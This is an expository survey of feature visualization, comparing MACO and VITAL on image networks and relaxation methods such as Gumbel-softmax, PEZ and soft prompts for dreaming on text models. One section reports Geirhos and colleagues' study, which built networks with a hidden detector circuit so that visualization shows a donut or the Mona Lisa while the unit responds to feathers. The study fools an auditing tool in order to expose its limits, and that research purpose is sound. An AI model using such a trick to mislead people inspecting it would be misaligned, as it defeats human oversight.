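A method that only slows the growth of high frequencies can still end up with too many of them. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found this excess in newer networks but not in older ones such as VGG (2014). When they used the Fourier method to dream an image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories in a vision transformer, the images had, on average, far more high-frequency energy than photographs do.

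Their own method, MACO, writes each Fourier coefficient as re^(iφ), with magnitude r and phase φ. It sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the optimiser change only the phases:

φ* = argmax E[f(τ(F⁻¹(re^(iφ))))].

Changing a phase slides a wave sideways without making it stronger, so fine noise cannot build up beyond the level found in photographs. MACO fixes magnitudes rather than phases because experiments have shown that people recognise objects mainly from phase. It is also a stricter version of the rule that Erhan and colleagues used, which fixed the length of the image. The squared length of an image is proportional to the sum of its squared Fourier magnitudes (Parseval's theorem), so their rule fixes the total energy, while MACO fixes the energy at each frequency.

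The optimiser still follows the gradient, using the chain rule to convert the gradient for the pixels into one for the phases. Besides the fixed magnitudes, MACO needs only two random transformations. One adds noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value, and the other crops the image to a quarter of its area on average. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest noise is about 50 times the worst rounding error from saving the file. Since the search favours images that keep their activation under such noise, details that rounding would destroy probably contribute little to the finished picture's activation.

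Fel and colleagues showed pictures dreamed on three networks to six other classifiers. In all 18 combinations, the classifier recognised the intended category more often in MACO's pictures than in the Fourier method's, by at least 11 percentage points. In the best case, VGG16 recognised 90% of the pictures MACO dreamed on a ResNet, a widely used convolutional network, and 20% of the Fourier method's.

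In an experiment with 174 participants, each person saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to choose the copy that would activate a given unit more. MACO's pictures helped them significantly more than the Fourier method's did. The Fourier method, which *Feature Visualization* had made standard, gave no significant advantage over seeing no dreamed pictures.

Fel and colleagues then removed parts of each method to see what is lost by making the images readable. They measured how strongly the dreamed images activated the category's logit and how far the images were from real photographs of the category in the network's internal activations.

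| Method, on one vision transformer | Logit | Distance from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.1 | 572 |
| MACO without its mask, crops and noise | 11.7 | 707 |
| Fourier method | 3.2 | 673 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 12.4 | 736 |

The mask hides the parts of the image that the optimiser changed least, and removing only the mask hardly affects the logit. The random transformations make the images look more like photographs but cut the activation by more than half, so choosing images by activation alone would favour the less realistic ones.

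Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realism doesn't guarantee a good explanation. If a network relies on an unnatural cue, an accurate picture of what activates it may have to depart from the statistics of photographs. The problem is greater for learned priors, which restrict the optimiser to images that a separate generator can produce. These give the most photorealistic results, but it is hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

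### Results on current architectures

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the pixels until the dreamed image produces a distribution of activations similar to that of real images, rather than maximising the activation directly. The method records the real images' activations in several layers, using either 50 images of the category or crops of images that strongly activate the neuron.

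The method compares two distributions by sorting the values in each and pairing them by rank. Suppose one channel has activations of 3, 9 and 1 at three places in the dreamed image, and the sorted averages for the real images are 2, 4 and 5. The method pairs 9 with 5, 3 with 4 and 1 with 2, and the loss is the mean squared difference, (16 + 1 + 1)/3 = 6. Gradient steps on the pixels reduce this loss. An image that repeats the same eye twenty times would have a high loss because it would produce too many high activations. For neurons in the middle of the network, the method also weights each activation by its relevance to the target, so that the grass behind a bird doesn't appear in the picture of a beak.

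Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on three convolutional networks and two vision transformers. In the table, the first number is the percentage of dreamed images that the network itself assigns to the intended category, and the second is the percentage that CLIP recognises. CLIP is a separate model trained to match images with text descriptions, used here as a rough stand-in for a human viewer.

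| Network | Fourier method | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Photographs (CLIP only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21 / 7 | 29 / 13 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 67 | 69 |
| ConvNeXt | 60 / 3 | 66 / 7 | – | 100 / 64 | 66 |
| DenseNet121 | 16 / 5 | 9 / 9 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 59 | 71 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25 / 2 | 44 / 4 | – | 100 / 68 | 65 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17 / 10 | 25 / 18 | – | 90 / 56 | 66 |

DeepInversion is an earlier method that also matches statistics of the network's internal activations, but it doesn't run on vision transformers. DenseNet121 assigns every image that DeepInversion generates from it to the right category, while CLIP recognises one in ten. The gap is wider for Plug-In Inversion, which relies on random transformations. ConvNeXt classifies 100% of that method's images correctly, and CLIP 2%.

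The first numbers for the Fourier method and MACO are low, even though both methods raise the logit of the intended category, because a category wins only if its logit is the highest of 1,000, and raising one logit doesn't hold the others down. For a MACO image of a Maltese dog, ResNet50 gave the highest probability to "silky terrier" and the next highest to "coral reef". The constraints also limit the activation that the search can reach. Gradient ascent can easily exceed natural activations, but it may not when the constraints are strong enough. Across 90 neurons inside ResNet50, the images from both methods activated their target neurons less, on average, than the 50 photographs that activate those neurons most.

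The comparison probably favours VITAL somewhat. Its reference images come from the category it is trying to depict, so some resemblance to that category is built in. The table's version of the Fourier method also uses MACO's two transformations instead of the longer list in *Feature Visualization*. However, VITAL also did better in a study with 58 participants, which doesn't depend on CLIP. When people described pictures in their own words, their descriptions of VITAL's images were considerably closer to the true category than their descriptions of the other methods' images.

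Görgün and colleagues report that people found VITAL's pictures of complex scenes, such as "vacuum cleaner" and "ambulance", hard to interpret. Matching distributions loses local detail, which gave a Persian cat and a husky unrealistic structure. In ViT-L-32, some categories, such as "scorpion" and "water snake", were not clearly visible. Participants were also unsure about the pictures for neurons inside ResNet50, where researchers most need help because these neurons have no labels.

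### Whether a readable picture can be trusted

A picture can be easy to read and still give a false idea of what the neuron does. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by building networks that deceive the method. In an image classifier called Inception-V1 they took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They trained a small detector E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a dreamed image, including the noise from which dreaming starts. Three further units combine these signals. With a large constant k, the circuit can be written as

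B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C.

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A behaves like the feather unit. During dreaming, E is 0, so C is 0 and A behaves like the donut unit. Dreaming on A therefore produces a donut, although A responds to feathers in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues copied the circuit so that dreaming on any output unit produced the picture for a different unit. In a variant, the pictures showed the Mona Lisa. The detector was right 99.5% of the time, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

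A second method, which needed no detector, added units to a ResNet-50. These units stay inactive on natural images and respond only to the unusually high activations that dreaming produces. Dreaming on any of the 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Both tricks require someone to tamper with the network. To test whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared how Inception-V1 processes dreamed images and photographs. For each output category, they generated a dreamed image, recorded the activations it caused in every layer, and computed the rank correlation between these activations and those caused by photographs of the same category. They rescaled the result so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different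 categories.

The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, meaning that a dreamed cat had about as much in common with photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza has. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a picture can show a cat in unusual colours or textures, but the mismatch extended into layers that other researchers describe as responding to parts of objects. The test covered only the output units of one older network and the method from *Feature Visualization*, so it doesn't establish how VITAL would do. VITAL ought to have an advantage because it matches internal activations directly.

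In the third part of the critique, Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on how well a researcher can predict a function from knowing exactly which inputs give its highest and lowest values. Suppose the function takes values between 0 and 1. If the researcher guesses the midpoint of its range for every other input, the guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The proof shows that, for neural networks in general, no other use of this knowledge can guarantee a smaller error.

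A case with one input variable shows why. Two functions can both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, one staying near 0 until just before the end and the other jumping almost to 1 straight away. They have the same maximum and minimum at the same inputs, but they differ by almost 1 at x = 0.5, so any single prediction there must be off by nearly 0.5 or more for one of them. L here limits how fast the function itself can change, and knowing that it is small helps only with the easier question of whether a value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

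This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks may behave much better. Participants in the study by Fel and colleagues predicted activations better after seeing MACO's pictures, so in practice a maximum must carry some information about other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues still consider dreaming useful for forming hypotheses, but they recommend against using it to confirm hypotheses or to audit a network that somebody else trained. They also advise combining it with dataset examples. The same limit would apply to a perfect method for dreaming on text.

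### What success on pixels implies for text

The image experiments support the first part of the usual explanation, that small gradient steps in pixel space add up to a large rise in the target. Every method described here, from the norm penalty to VITAL, changes the objective, the constraints or the coordinates but still follows a gradient. Dreaming can also produce readable pictures on vision transformers, so the transformer architecture alone cannot explain why it doesn't work directly on language models.

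But none of these experiments varied discreteness, since even the worst noise image is a valid input once its pixel values are rounded. Ascent on pixels also gave unreadable results until researchers added a suitable constraint, so if a naive attempt on a language model produces gibberish, the cause could be a missing constraint on the text as well as the gaps between tokens.

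## Experiments that made text continuous and converted it back

Since 2018, several groups have run gradient ascent on continuous versions of text and converted the output back into real tokens, with very uneven results. Their methods differ in which points between tokens the optimiser can use and in how they convert those points back.

### Four relaxations

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, compared four relaxations on the same networks. They write the input as a list of embedding vectors E and the activation of the target neuron as f(E). The simplest relaxation treats the embeddings as if they were pixels:

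argmax_E f(E).

When the ascent ends, the program projects each of these free embeddings onto the nearest token.

Another option is to work on the one-hot vectors. For real text E = XM, where M is the embedding matrix and each row of X is a one-hot vector. Dropping the requirement that the rows be one-hot gives

argmax_X f(XM).

Every word now has a weight, which can be any number, including a negative one. In the toy vocabulary with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1), the weights (5, −2, 0) produce the point (5, −4), which is far from all three words. If the vocabulary's embeddings span the space, this search can reach the same points as free embeddings. Like the Fourier method for images, it changes the direction of each step but not the set of possible inputs. To get text back, the program takes the word with the largest weight in each row.

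A softmax keeps the weights within bounds. It turns a row x into

p_v = exp(x_v) / Σ_u exp(x_u),

so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The input is then a true mixture of words, though the best mixture may still be far from any single one.

Gumbel-softmax pushes the mixture towards a single word while the search is still running. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each weight, divides by a temperature τ and applies the softmax again:

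p^gbl = softmax[(log p + g)/τ], with g_v = −log(−log u_v),

where each u_v is a random number between 0 and 1. With this particular noise, word v comes out on top with probability exactly p_v, so picking the largest entry amounts to drawing a word at random from p. The temperature controls how much of the mixture goes to the winner. Leaving the noise aside, two words with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 keep those weights at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 they get 0.98 and 0.02. The researcher starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually, a process called annealing. By the end, the network receives something very close to real text, and the activation that guides the optimiser is close to what the words alone would produce.

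### Taking the gradient at real tokens

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, keep a continuous vector for each position but never run the network on it. Their algorithm, PEZ, alternates between two operations. In the notation for maximising a target, they are

P′ = Proj(P), P ← P + η∇f(P′).

P holds the continuous vectors, and Proj replaces each with the nearest token embedding. The network runs on the projected tokens P′, and the program adds the gradient computed at P′ to P.

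The calculation is not strictly correct. A small change in P usually leaves P′ unchanged, so the true derivative of f(Proj(P)) is zero almost everywhere. To get a usable gradient, the method ignores the projection in the backward pass and uses the gradient at P′ as the gradient at P. This straight-through approach comes from training networks whose weights may take only a few values, such as −1 and 1. Engineers keep a real-valued copy of each weight, round it for the forward pass, and apply the gradient to the copy.

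The copy matters because it accumulates small steps. In the worked example, the bell curve peaks at 1 and the tokens are at 0, 1 and 2. With steps of 0.05, a method that projects after every step never leaves the token at 0, because 0.05 is closer to 0 than to 1 and the projection undoes the move. In PEZ, the copy keeps moving to the right. After eleven steps it is at 0.55, where the nearest token is the one at 1, and the activation jumps from almost 0 to 1. The slope at that token is zero, so the search stays there. If the vocabulary lacked the token at 1, the copy would go back and forth around the midpoint and PEZ would switch between two useless tokens, but it would never return the empty point between them as a solution.

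PEZ shares a limitation with the swap estimate. The gradient stays the same until the projected prompt changes, so the copy moves in a straight line based on the slope at one prompt. If that slope points the wrong way, taking more steps along it doesn't help.

Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find useful prompts rather than to dream on neurons, but the optimisation has the same form. In one task, the algorithm searched for ten tokens that, placed before a text, would help GPT-2 Large classify it. On news stories in four categories, its prompts reached 77% accuracy, against 74% to 75% for two methods that project after every step. On film reviews, all three methods reached about 88%. Vectors optimised freely and never converted into tokens reached 93% on both datasets, so requiring real tokens lowered accuracy, especially on the news stories.

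They also searched for eight tokens whose representation in CLIP, the model that matches images with texts, was as close as possible to a given picture's. For a photograph of a campfire under the Milky Way, the result included "campfire" and "milkyway" among fragments of gibberish. An image generator given such prompts produced pictures similar to the originals. Projecting after every step worked almost as well here. On one set of images, the average similarity was 0.697 for PEZ and 0.688 and 0.689 for the other two methods. CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, so gradient-based methods can find relevant words in a transformer when many words each bring the prompt a little closer to the goal.

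### Success on small recurrent networks

Poerner and colleagues tested their four relaxations on Imaginet, a pair of small recurrent networks that share one table of word embeddings. A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward in its hidden layer, which here had 1,024 neurons. They trained both networks on 566,435 captions of everyday photographs, one to predict the next word of the caption and the other to predict visual features of the photograph.

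The researchers randomly picked 160 neurons in the projection layer, the last layer, which turns the hidden state into predictions. In the language network, each of these neurons holds the score for one possible next word. For each neuron, they optimised a five-word input, converted it into real words and measured the activation those words produced. They compared this with the activation from the best five-word example they found by searching the corpus.

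Free embeddings, unconstrained weights and plain softmax all did worse than corpus search. The optimised free embeddings had a mean cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest word, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Projection therefore replaced each vector with a word that was only weakly similar to it.

Gumbel-softmax beat corpus search by a wide margin, and the difference was significant for both networks (paired t-tests, p < 0.001). The table shows some of the results. The misspellings come from Imaginet's dictionary.

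| Target neuron | Best sequence in the corpus | Result of Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Visual network, neuron 315 | "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" (48.44) | "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" (64.46) |
| Visual network, neuron 1006 | "goalie outfit throwing a ball" (65.00) | "footplate goalie pitchers racecourse bat" (75.30) |
| Next word "umbrella" | "a woman sitting under an" (13.28) | "campbell lawn raincoat under an" (17.54) |
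| Next word "race" | "finish line at a horse" (9.45) | "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (13.32) |

The pizza neuron's activation rose by a third. The corpus's best sequence for the "race" neuron mentions only horses, but the dreamed sequences showed that the neuron also responds to motorcycles. Words like "a" and "and" are common in captions but rarely appeared in the optimised inputs for the visual network, which suggests that they do little to activate it. Such words did matter in the language network, for example "under an" before "umbrella".

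Single neurons in the hidden layer were too easy a test, because their activation function levels off and almost any method can bring them close to their maximum. Poerner and colleagues therefore grouped hidden neurons that tend to be active together and maximised the average activation of each group. Gumbel-softmax again beat corpus search in both networks.

Since the networks and targets were the same for every relaxation, the difference in results must come from the methods. Plain softmax already kept the input a mixture of words. Gumbel-softmax added noise and a falling temperature, which made the optimiser settle on single words while it could still adjust to their effects. This is good evidence that the gap between mixtures and words was the main obstacle in these networks, but weaker evidence about dreaming in general, since Poerner and colleagues judged success by activation alone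 and their sequences are far from fluent.

### The same method on BERT

BERT, a transformer Google published in 2018, was a much harder case. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) applied Gumbel-softmax to it and compared the results with corpus search. To help the optimiser, they started each run from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that most activated the target neuron. They let the optimiser change anything from one word to the whole sentence, but not the special markers that BERT expects at the start and end. When they let it change the markers too, the method failed completely.

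The results were unpredictable, and the search found a sentence with a high activation for some neurons but not for others. It succeeded more often, though not always, when it had to replace only one word. In a run that Bäuerle and Wexler count as a success, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, and the sentence soon turned into gibberish. The final activation was often lower than the starting sentence's. They don't give a success rate, so BERT and Imaginet are hard to compare numerically.

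To find out what went wrong, the researchers examined runs that changed one word, since it is feasible to test every token in the vocabulary at a single position and find the best one. For one neuron the best token was "hands", but it had a very low weight in the mixture during annealing. The optimiser gradually eliminated tokens until only three word fragments remained, "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly.

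The derivative of Gumbel-softmax explains why a discarded token seldom returns. For the score x_v of token v it is

∂f/∂x_v = (p_v/τ)(e_v·∇f − ē·∇f),

where p_v is now the token's weight in the noisy mixture, ē is the embedding of the whole mixture, and the gradient ∇f comes from the network's response to ē. The bracket compares the token with the current average and can be large for a token worth having. But the factor p_v multiplies it. A token with a weight of 0.001 gets a hundredth of the push that a token with a weight of 0.1 and the same bracket gets. The noise does put an unlikely token on top now and then, and this becomes rarer as the token's underlying weight falls. If "hands" does poorly while the temperature is high and everything is mixed together, it has little chance later, when it would do well by itself.

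Bäuerle and Wexler found a different problem in a neuron that responds to the word "for". They measured its activation on the tokens whose embeddings lie closest to "for". None activated it nearly as strongly as "for" did, and none ranked among the top thirty in the vocabulary. The activation may well stay flat until very close to "for", as in the narrow bell curve, but the experiment tested only the neighbouring tokens, not the points between them.

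### Reconstructing a layer

The same technique worked comparatively well when Bäuerle and Wexler used it instead to reconstruct a sentence from its activations in BERT. They saved the activations of an entire layer, then started from a random sentence of the same length and optimised it to match them. This recovered most of the original sentence for the early layers. For later layers there were more mistakes, but some of the wrong words were close in meaning to the originals, such as "interests" for "duties" and "venues" for "sites".

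This shows that the code worked and that gradients can guide a relaxed search in BERT. Reconstruction is easier than dreaming for two reasons. First, the saved activations come from a real sentence, so real tokens can reduce the mismatch to zero, and no mixture can do better. In dreaming, a mixture can score higher than every real token. Second, reconstruction has a far more detailed goal, since each layer of BERT base has 768 activations per token, or 7,680 for a ten-token sentence. A word with a similar meaning matches many of these and lowers the mismatch, so the search can improve gradually. Dreaming for a single neuron uses only one activation, which may not change at all until the search finds the right token.

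Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost never produce identical activations at the last token in models such as GPT-2, where each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The proof assumes smooth components, random initial weights and training by gradient descent. Reconstruction in these models thus has a single right answer, though it may be hard to find. The proof doesn't cover BERT, where a token's activations also depend on later tokens.

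Even a search that uses free embeddings can recover the original text. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed ten-token web texts from the last layer of the smallest GPT-2. Their program works from left to right, one token at a time. It adjusts a free embedding until the resulting activations match the saved ones, then runs the network on the tokens closest to that embedding, one by one, until one produces a match. With at most 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per position, it recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly. Doubling the steps and allowing 10,000 candidates raised this to 97.5%.

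GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the second setting can test a fifth of the vocabulary at a position, and this direct testing explains some of the success. But where the program chose the wrong token, the right one was usually near the top of the list. The free embedding had ended up close to the right token, unlike those of Poerner and colleagues, presumably because almost no embeddings elsewhere would have matched this target.

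The errors were mostly common words and punctuation, led by "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to crowding: many embeddings in that region point in nearly the same direction, so a tiny error can make the wrong one the nearest. In BERT, too, "for", "and" and the commas were among the first to be lost. Bäuerle and Wexler suggest that BERT can represent the sentence's meaning without them. The GPT-2 results make crowding a plausible alternative, though nobody has checked it on BERT's embeddings in this experiment.

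### How far BERT's optimum lies from any word

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues took the opposite approach to Gumbel-softmax and optimised word weights without any constraints. The input had a single free position between BERT's start and end markers. They ran 5,000 steps of gradient ascent for each of 924 neurons, 77 from each of the 12 layers. For comparison, they tried all 30,522 words in BERT's vocabulary on every neuron.

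The optimised inputs produced a mean activation of 42.5, while the best word for each neuron produced a mean of 1.28, or 3% as much. The optimised vectors were only 1.29 times as long as the word embeddings, so length is unlikely to account for the difference. The mean cosine similarity between an optimised vector and its nearest word was 0.124. In the same space, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit", so a similarity of 0.124 indicates no real relation between the vector and the word.

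Baeumel and colleagues tried every word, so their data separate two losses that other experiments combine. First, no word activates a neuron nearly as strongly as the optimised input does, so even a perfect conversion would lose 97% of the activation. Second, projection picks the word closest to the optimised input, and for 99.7% of the neurons this was not the word that activated the neuron most. A better relaxation or conversion rule could reduce the second loss but not the first.

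Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT don't encode words and that any explanation in terms of words misses most of what a neuron responds to. They therefore criticise Gumbel-softmax for forcing the input to converge to words, which rules out an optimum between them. But BERT only receives tokens, so an activation of 42.5 that no token can cause may reveal as little about what the neuron normally does as the noise patterns from unconstrained ascent reveal about an image classifier. The researchers themselves mention that the vectors could be adversarial inputs and report that early trials with a regulariser brought them closer to words. One-word inputs are also unusual text, and neurons that respond to a word in context could have scored low simply because the context was missing.

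They got more word-like results from groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, they selected the k neurons that the word activated most, relative to the highest activation that any word produced in that neuron, and maximised the group's average. With 10 neurons, the word closest to the optimised input was never the one used to choose the group. It was that word in 48% of cases with 100 neurons, 67% with 250 and 65% with 450. With 450 neurons, the optimised input activated the group only 1.7 times as strongly as the word did. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure is somewhat circular, since it builds a target that a known word already activates, so it falls between dreaming and reconstruction. The results also suggest that larger groups make better targets for relaxation, because fewer points away from the words can strongly activate all the neurons at once.

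### A relaxation that settles on readable labels

A softmax mixture can also converge on a sensible word in a much larger transformer. In *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, Schulz and Fallows (2025) used one to find a one-word label for what a feature responds to. They asked Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, whether a given word in a sentence is an example of a certain concept, with the mixture in place of the concept's name. A label is good if the model's answers agree with the feature's actual activations.

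They minimised the sum

L = L_acc − λ₁ Σ p_v log p_v + λ₂ Σ p_v log(p_v/q_v).

L_acc measures how badly the answers predict the activations. The middle term is the entropy of the mixture, which is zero when one token has all the weight, so minimizing it pushes the mixture toward a single token, as the falling temperature does in Gumbel-softmax. In the last term, q_v is the probability the model assigns to token v at that position in the question, and the term discourages labels that would sound odd there.

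The test features were artificial, with an activation of 1 on certain words and 0 on the rest. For animals, the weight gathered on "animal" after about 500 steps. For numbers it settled on "number", for mammals on the fragment "mamm", and for Chinese text on the Chinese word for "Chinese". The search failed on mammals when the training sentences contained few other animals, returning "animal", which was nearly as accurate on those sentences. It also failed on palindromes, returning "a", because the model couldn't recognise palindromes even when given the right label. Schulz and Fallows tuned the settings for each feature, with learning rates from 0.03 to 0.5, and don't know whether one set would work for all.

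This search optimizes the quality of the model's answers rather than the activation of a neuron inside it, which makes the search much easier. In the run for animals, "Anim" and "rabbit" gained weight for a while before "animal" ended up with the most. Related tokens evidently improved the answers too, and the gradient could follow that improvement. The neuron for "for" provides no such gradual improvement to follow. When there is only one token to choose, it is also possible to test every token in the vocabulary directly, as Baeumel and colleagues did.

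### Why it worked on Imaginet and not on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler offer three possible reasons for the failure on BERT: the model is more complex than its predecessors, annealing throws out good tokens, and some neurons respond only to particular tokens.

Complexity is the least convincing of these explanations. The same technique could reconstruct sentences from BERT's activations, and a softmax mixture found labels in a model with 8 billion parameters. Reconstruction can be harder in larger models, but not reliably so. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) used a softmax relaxation to recover random token sequences from a model's logits. For five-token sequences, it recovered 93.7% from a GPT-2 with 85 million parameters and 92.2% from one with 1.5 billion. With two Qwen models, recovery fell from 67.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 42.4% at 3 billion. None of these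 experiments measured how hard it is to dream on a single neuron.

The comparison with Imaginet also changes both the model and the type of target. Poerner and colleagues dreamed on output neurons and on groups of hidden ones. Training pushes an output neuron to respond to many inputs. For example, many captions can lead up to "umbrella", and "calzone" and "pizzas" both point to the same kind of picture. Training puts no such pressure on a single neuron in the middle of BERT. If someone ran Gumbel-softmax on BERT's own output scores and it worked, the type of target would be the likelier explanation for the difference in results. If it failed there too, the model would become a more likely explanation.

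Bäuerle and Wexler provide direct evidence for annealing, since they watched "hands" lose its weight and confirmed that it was the best token. Skapars and colleagues support the case indirectly. Their algorithm, SODA, multiplies every score x by 0.9 after each step, which pulls the mixture back towards equal weights and makes it harder for a token to drop out for good. It also sometimes resets the optimiser's running averages and occasionally starts afresh. With all its components, SODA recovered 79.5% of random sequences of up to ten tokens from a model with 33 million parameters, compared with 20.0% without the 0.9 decay. The decay may also help for other reasons, but it is a suitable remedy for premature elimination.

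Token-specific neurons probably explain some of these eliminations. In the derivative above, a token gains weight only if the gradient at the mixture favours it. When a neuron responds to one token and not to anything near it, the gradient at a broad mixture contains little information about that token, so it doesn't reliably increase the token's weight before the temperature falls. If this explanation is right, annealing removes the token because the neuron is so specific, and slower annealing would help only if the gradient at some mixture favoured the right token. However, the evidence for such neurons in BERT is a single example, and Bäuerle and Wexler don't say how common they are.

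None of these failures proves that relaxation cannot work on a language model, because the results depend heavily on the details of the optimiser. In the experiments of Skapars and colleagues, free embeddings recovered 24.6% of the sequences and a plain softmax 23.4%, so the choice between these relaxations made little difference. PEZ recovered 14.1%, and two token searches given similar computing time recovered 11.8% and 10.1%. SODA uses the same plain softmax but handles the optimisation steps differently, which more than triples the success rate. A researcher who had tried only the plain version might have blamed the gaps between tokens for a failure that better optimisation could largely repair. This may not hold for the BERT neurons that Baeumel and colleagues studied, because reconstruction has an exact solution among real tokens, while no real tokens came close to the relaxed optimum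 for those neurons.

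## Comparisons that separate discreteness from modality

A fair test of the usual explanation makes the input continuous or discrete without also switching between text and images. Several groups have run experiments of this kind, mostly for other purposes. (Work on adversarial inputs to models that accept both pictures and text makes the comparison within one network, but there the continuous input is also the visual one, so both factors still change together.)

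### Continuous prompts for a language model

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, adapted T5, a family of text models from Google, to new tasks without changing its weights. They placed a soft prompt, a short list of free embeddings, in front of each question and improved it by gradient steps. In the simplest form, one step is

P ← P + η∇ log p(y | P, x),

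where P is the soft prompt, x the embedded question and y the right answer. This is gradient ascent on part of the input. It differs from dreaming in its target, which is the model's success on a whole set of labelled examples rather than the activation of one neuron.

On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language comprehension tests, the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, did as well with a soft prompt as with all its weights retrained. Five soft-prompt vectors for that model contain only 20,480 numbers. So a language model's architecture and training don't prevent gradient ascent on its input from working. Restricting the prompt to text does reduce performance, since PEZ's tokens did worse than free vectors on news stories. That comparison used the same model and modality, so neither can explain the gap. Some of the gap may come from the search, since PEZ may not have found the best ten tokens.

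Lester and colleagues also looked up the tokens nearest to their trained vectors. The neighbours of a single vector tended to have similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", which wasn't true of random vectors. Vectors that had started as the name of a possible answer often stayed close to it. However, the prompts made little sense when read as a sequence.

### What the nearest tokens reveal

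The nearest tokens can in fact be almost anything. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large to minimise

ℓ(P) + γ‖P − E‖²/n.

Here ℓ(P) measures the model's errors on a task, E holds the embeddings of an n-token text the researchers chose in advance, and γ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that text. The search started at E. The researchers used 62 texts unrelated to the task, which were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences from the Pile. The table gives averages over all 62. Overlap measures how closely the words of the converted prompt match the chosen text.

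| Task | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, held near unrelated text | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer wanted | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One prompt that grades film reviews about as well as an unrestricted one converts exactly into a line of C++ code. When the match was imperfect, a word related to the task sometimes appeared. In another prompt for film reviews, for example, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep". Khashabi and colleagues also kept prompts near accurate descriptions of the task. These lost about 1.5% of their accuracy on average, the same as prompts kept near irrelevant text, so searching near a relevant text was no better. The effect was weak for prompts of four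 tokens, where the overlap fell below 60%, and stronger in larger models.

The explanation is partly geometric. Projection divides embedding space into cells, one for each token, and every point in a cell converts to the same token. Gradient ascent can therefore end at a point that produces a high activation but converts to a token that produces almost none, as in the earlier worked example. In a real model, each cell has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and its points are processed by every layer of the network, so points in the same cell can have very different effects.

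Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EmbedGrad*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They started with the embeddings of an ordinary prompt suited to the task, such as "please reason step by step" for mathematics, and adjusted them for 5 to 10 passes over the training data. Afterwards, the nearest token to every optimised vector was still the original one. They conclude that the optimisation refines the prompt and preserves its meaning. On a set of mathematical problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, rose from 14.74% to 58.96%.

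Both findings can hold because both searches started at a text and stayed in that text's cells, so the nearest tokens only reflect the starting point. Khashabi and colleagues started from irrelevant text and got irrelevant text back, while Hou and colleagues started from a suitable prompt and got a suitable one. Hou's result therefore can't show that the vectors kept the prompt's meaning, since Khashabi's shows that vectors can stay next to a text and do something unrelated to it. The closeness measure can't show it either, because it is a softmax over dot products, which becomes sharper as a vector gets longer. A high value identifies the cell but gives little information about how far the vector has moved within it.

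Hou and colleagues don't discuss projection, but its effect can also be worked out from EmbedGrad's figures. If every vector's nearest token is the original one, converting the optimised prompt to text returns the original prompt, whose accuracy was 14.74%. The whole 44-point gain would then vanish, because it comes from movement inside cells. The size of the gain is a little uncertain, because the results by difficulty level add up to 158 correct answers out of 251, whereas the overall figure implies 148. The gain also may not reflect better mathematics. With the original prompt, the model got stuck repeating its last phrase in more than two-thirds of its failed solutions, and the new vectors nearly eliminated this. The 7-billion-parameter version began at 56% and gained 9 points.

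Waywardness also limits what a fluency constraint can do. Constraints made dreaming work on images, but Khashabi and colleagues argue that a similar approach on text, maximising the target for the vectors multiplied by the fluency of their nearest tokens, has degenerate solutions. The optimiser can settle on any fluent text and then move the vectors within that text's cells until the target is high, so the readable text has no connection with the result. Measuring the target on the tokens themselves prevents this, but may reduce performance. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) added rewards for interpretability to PEZ and one other prompt-search method, and found a trade-off on GPT-2 between how interpretable a prompt was and how well it did its task.

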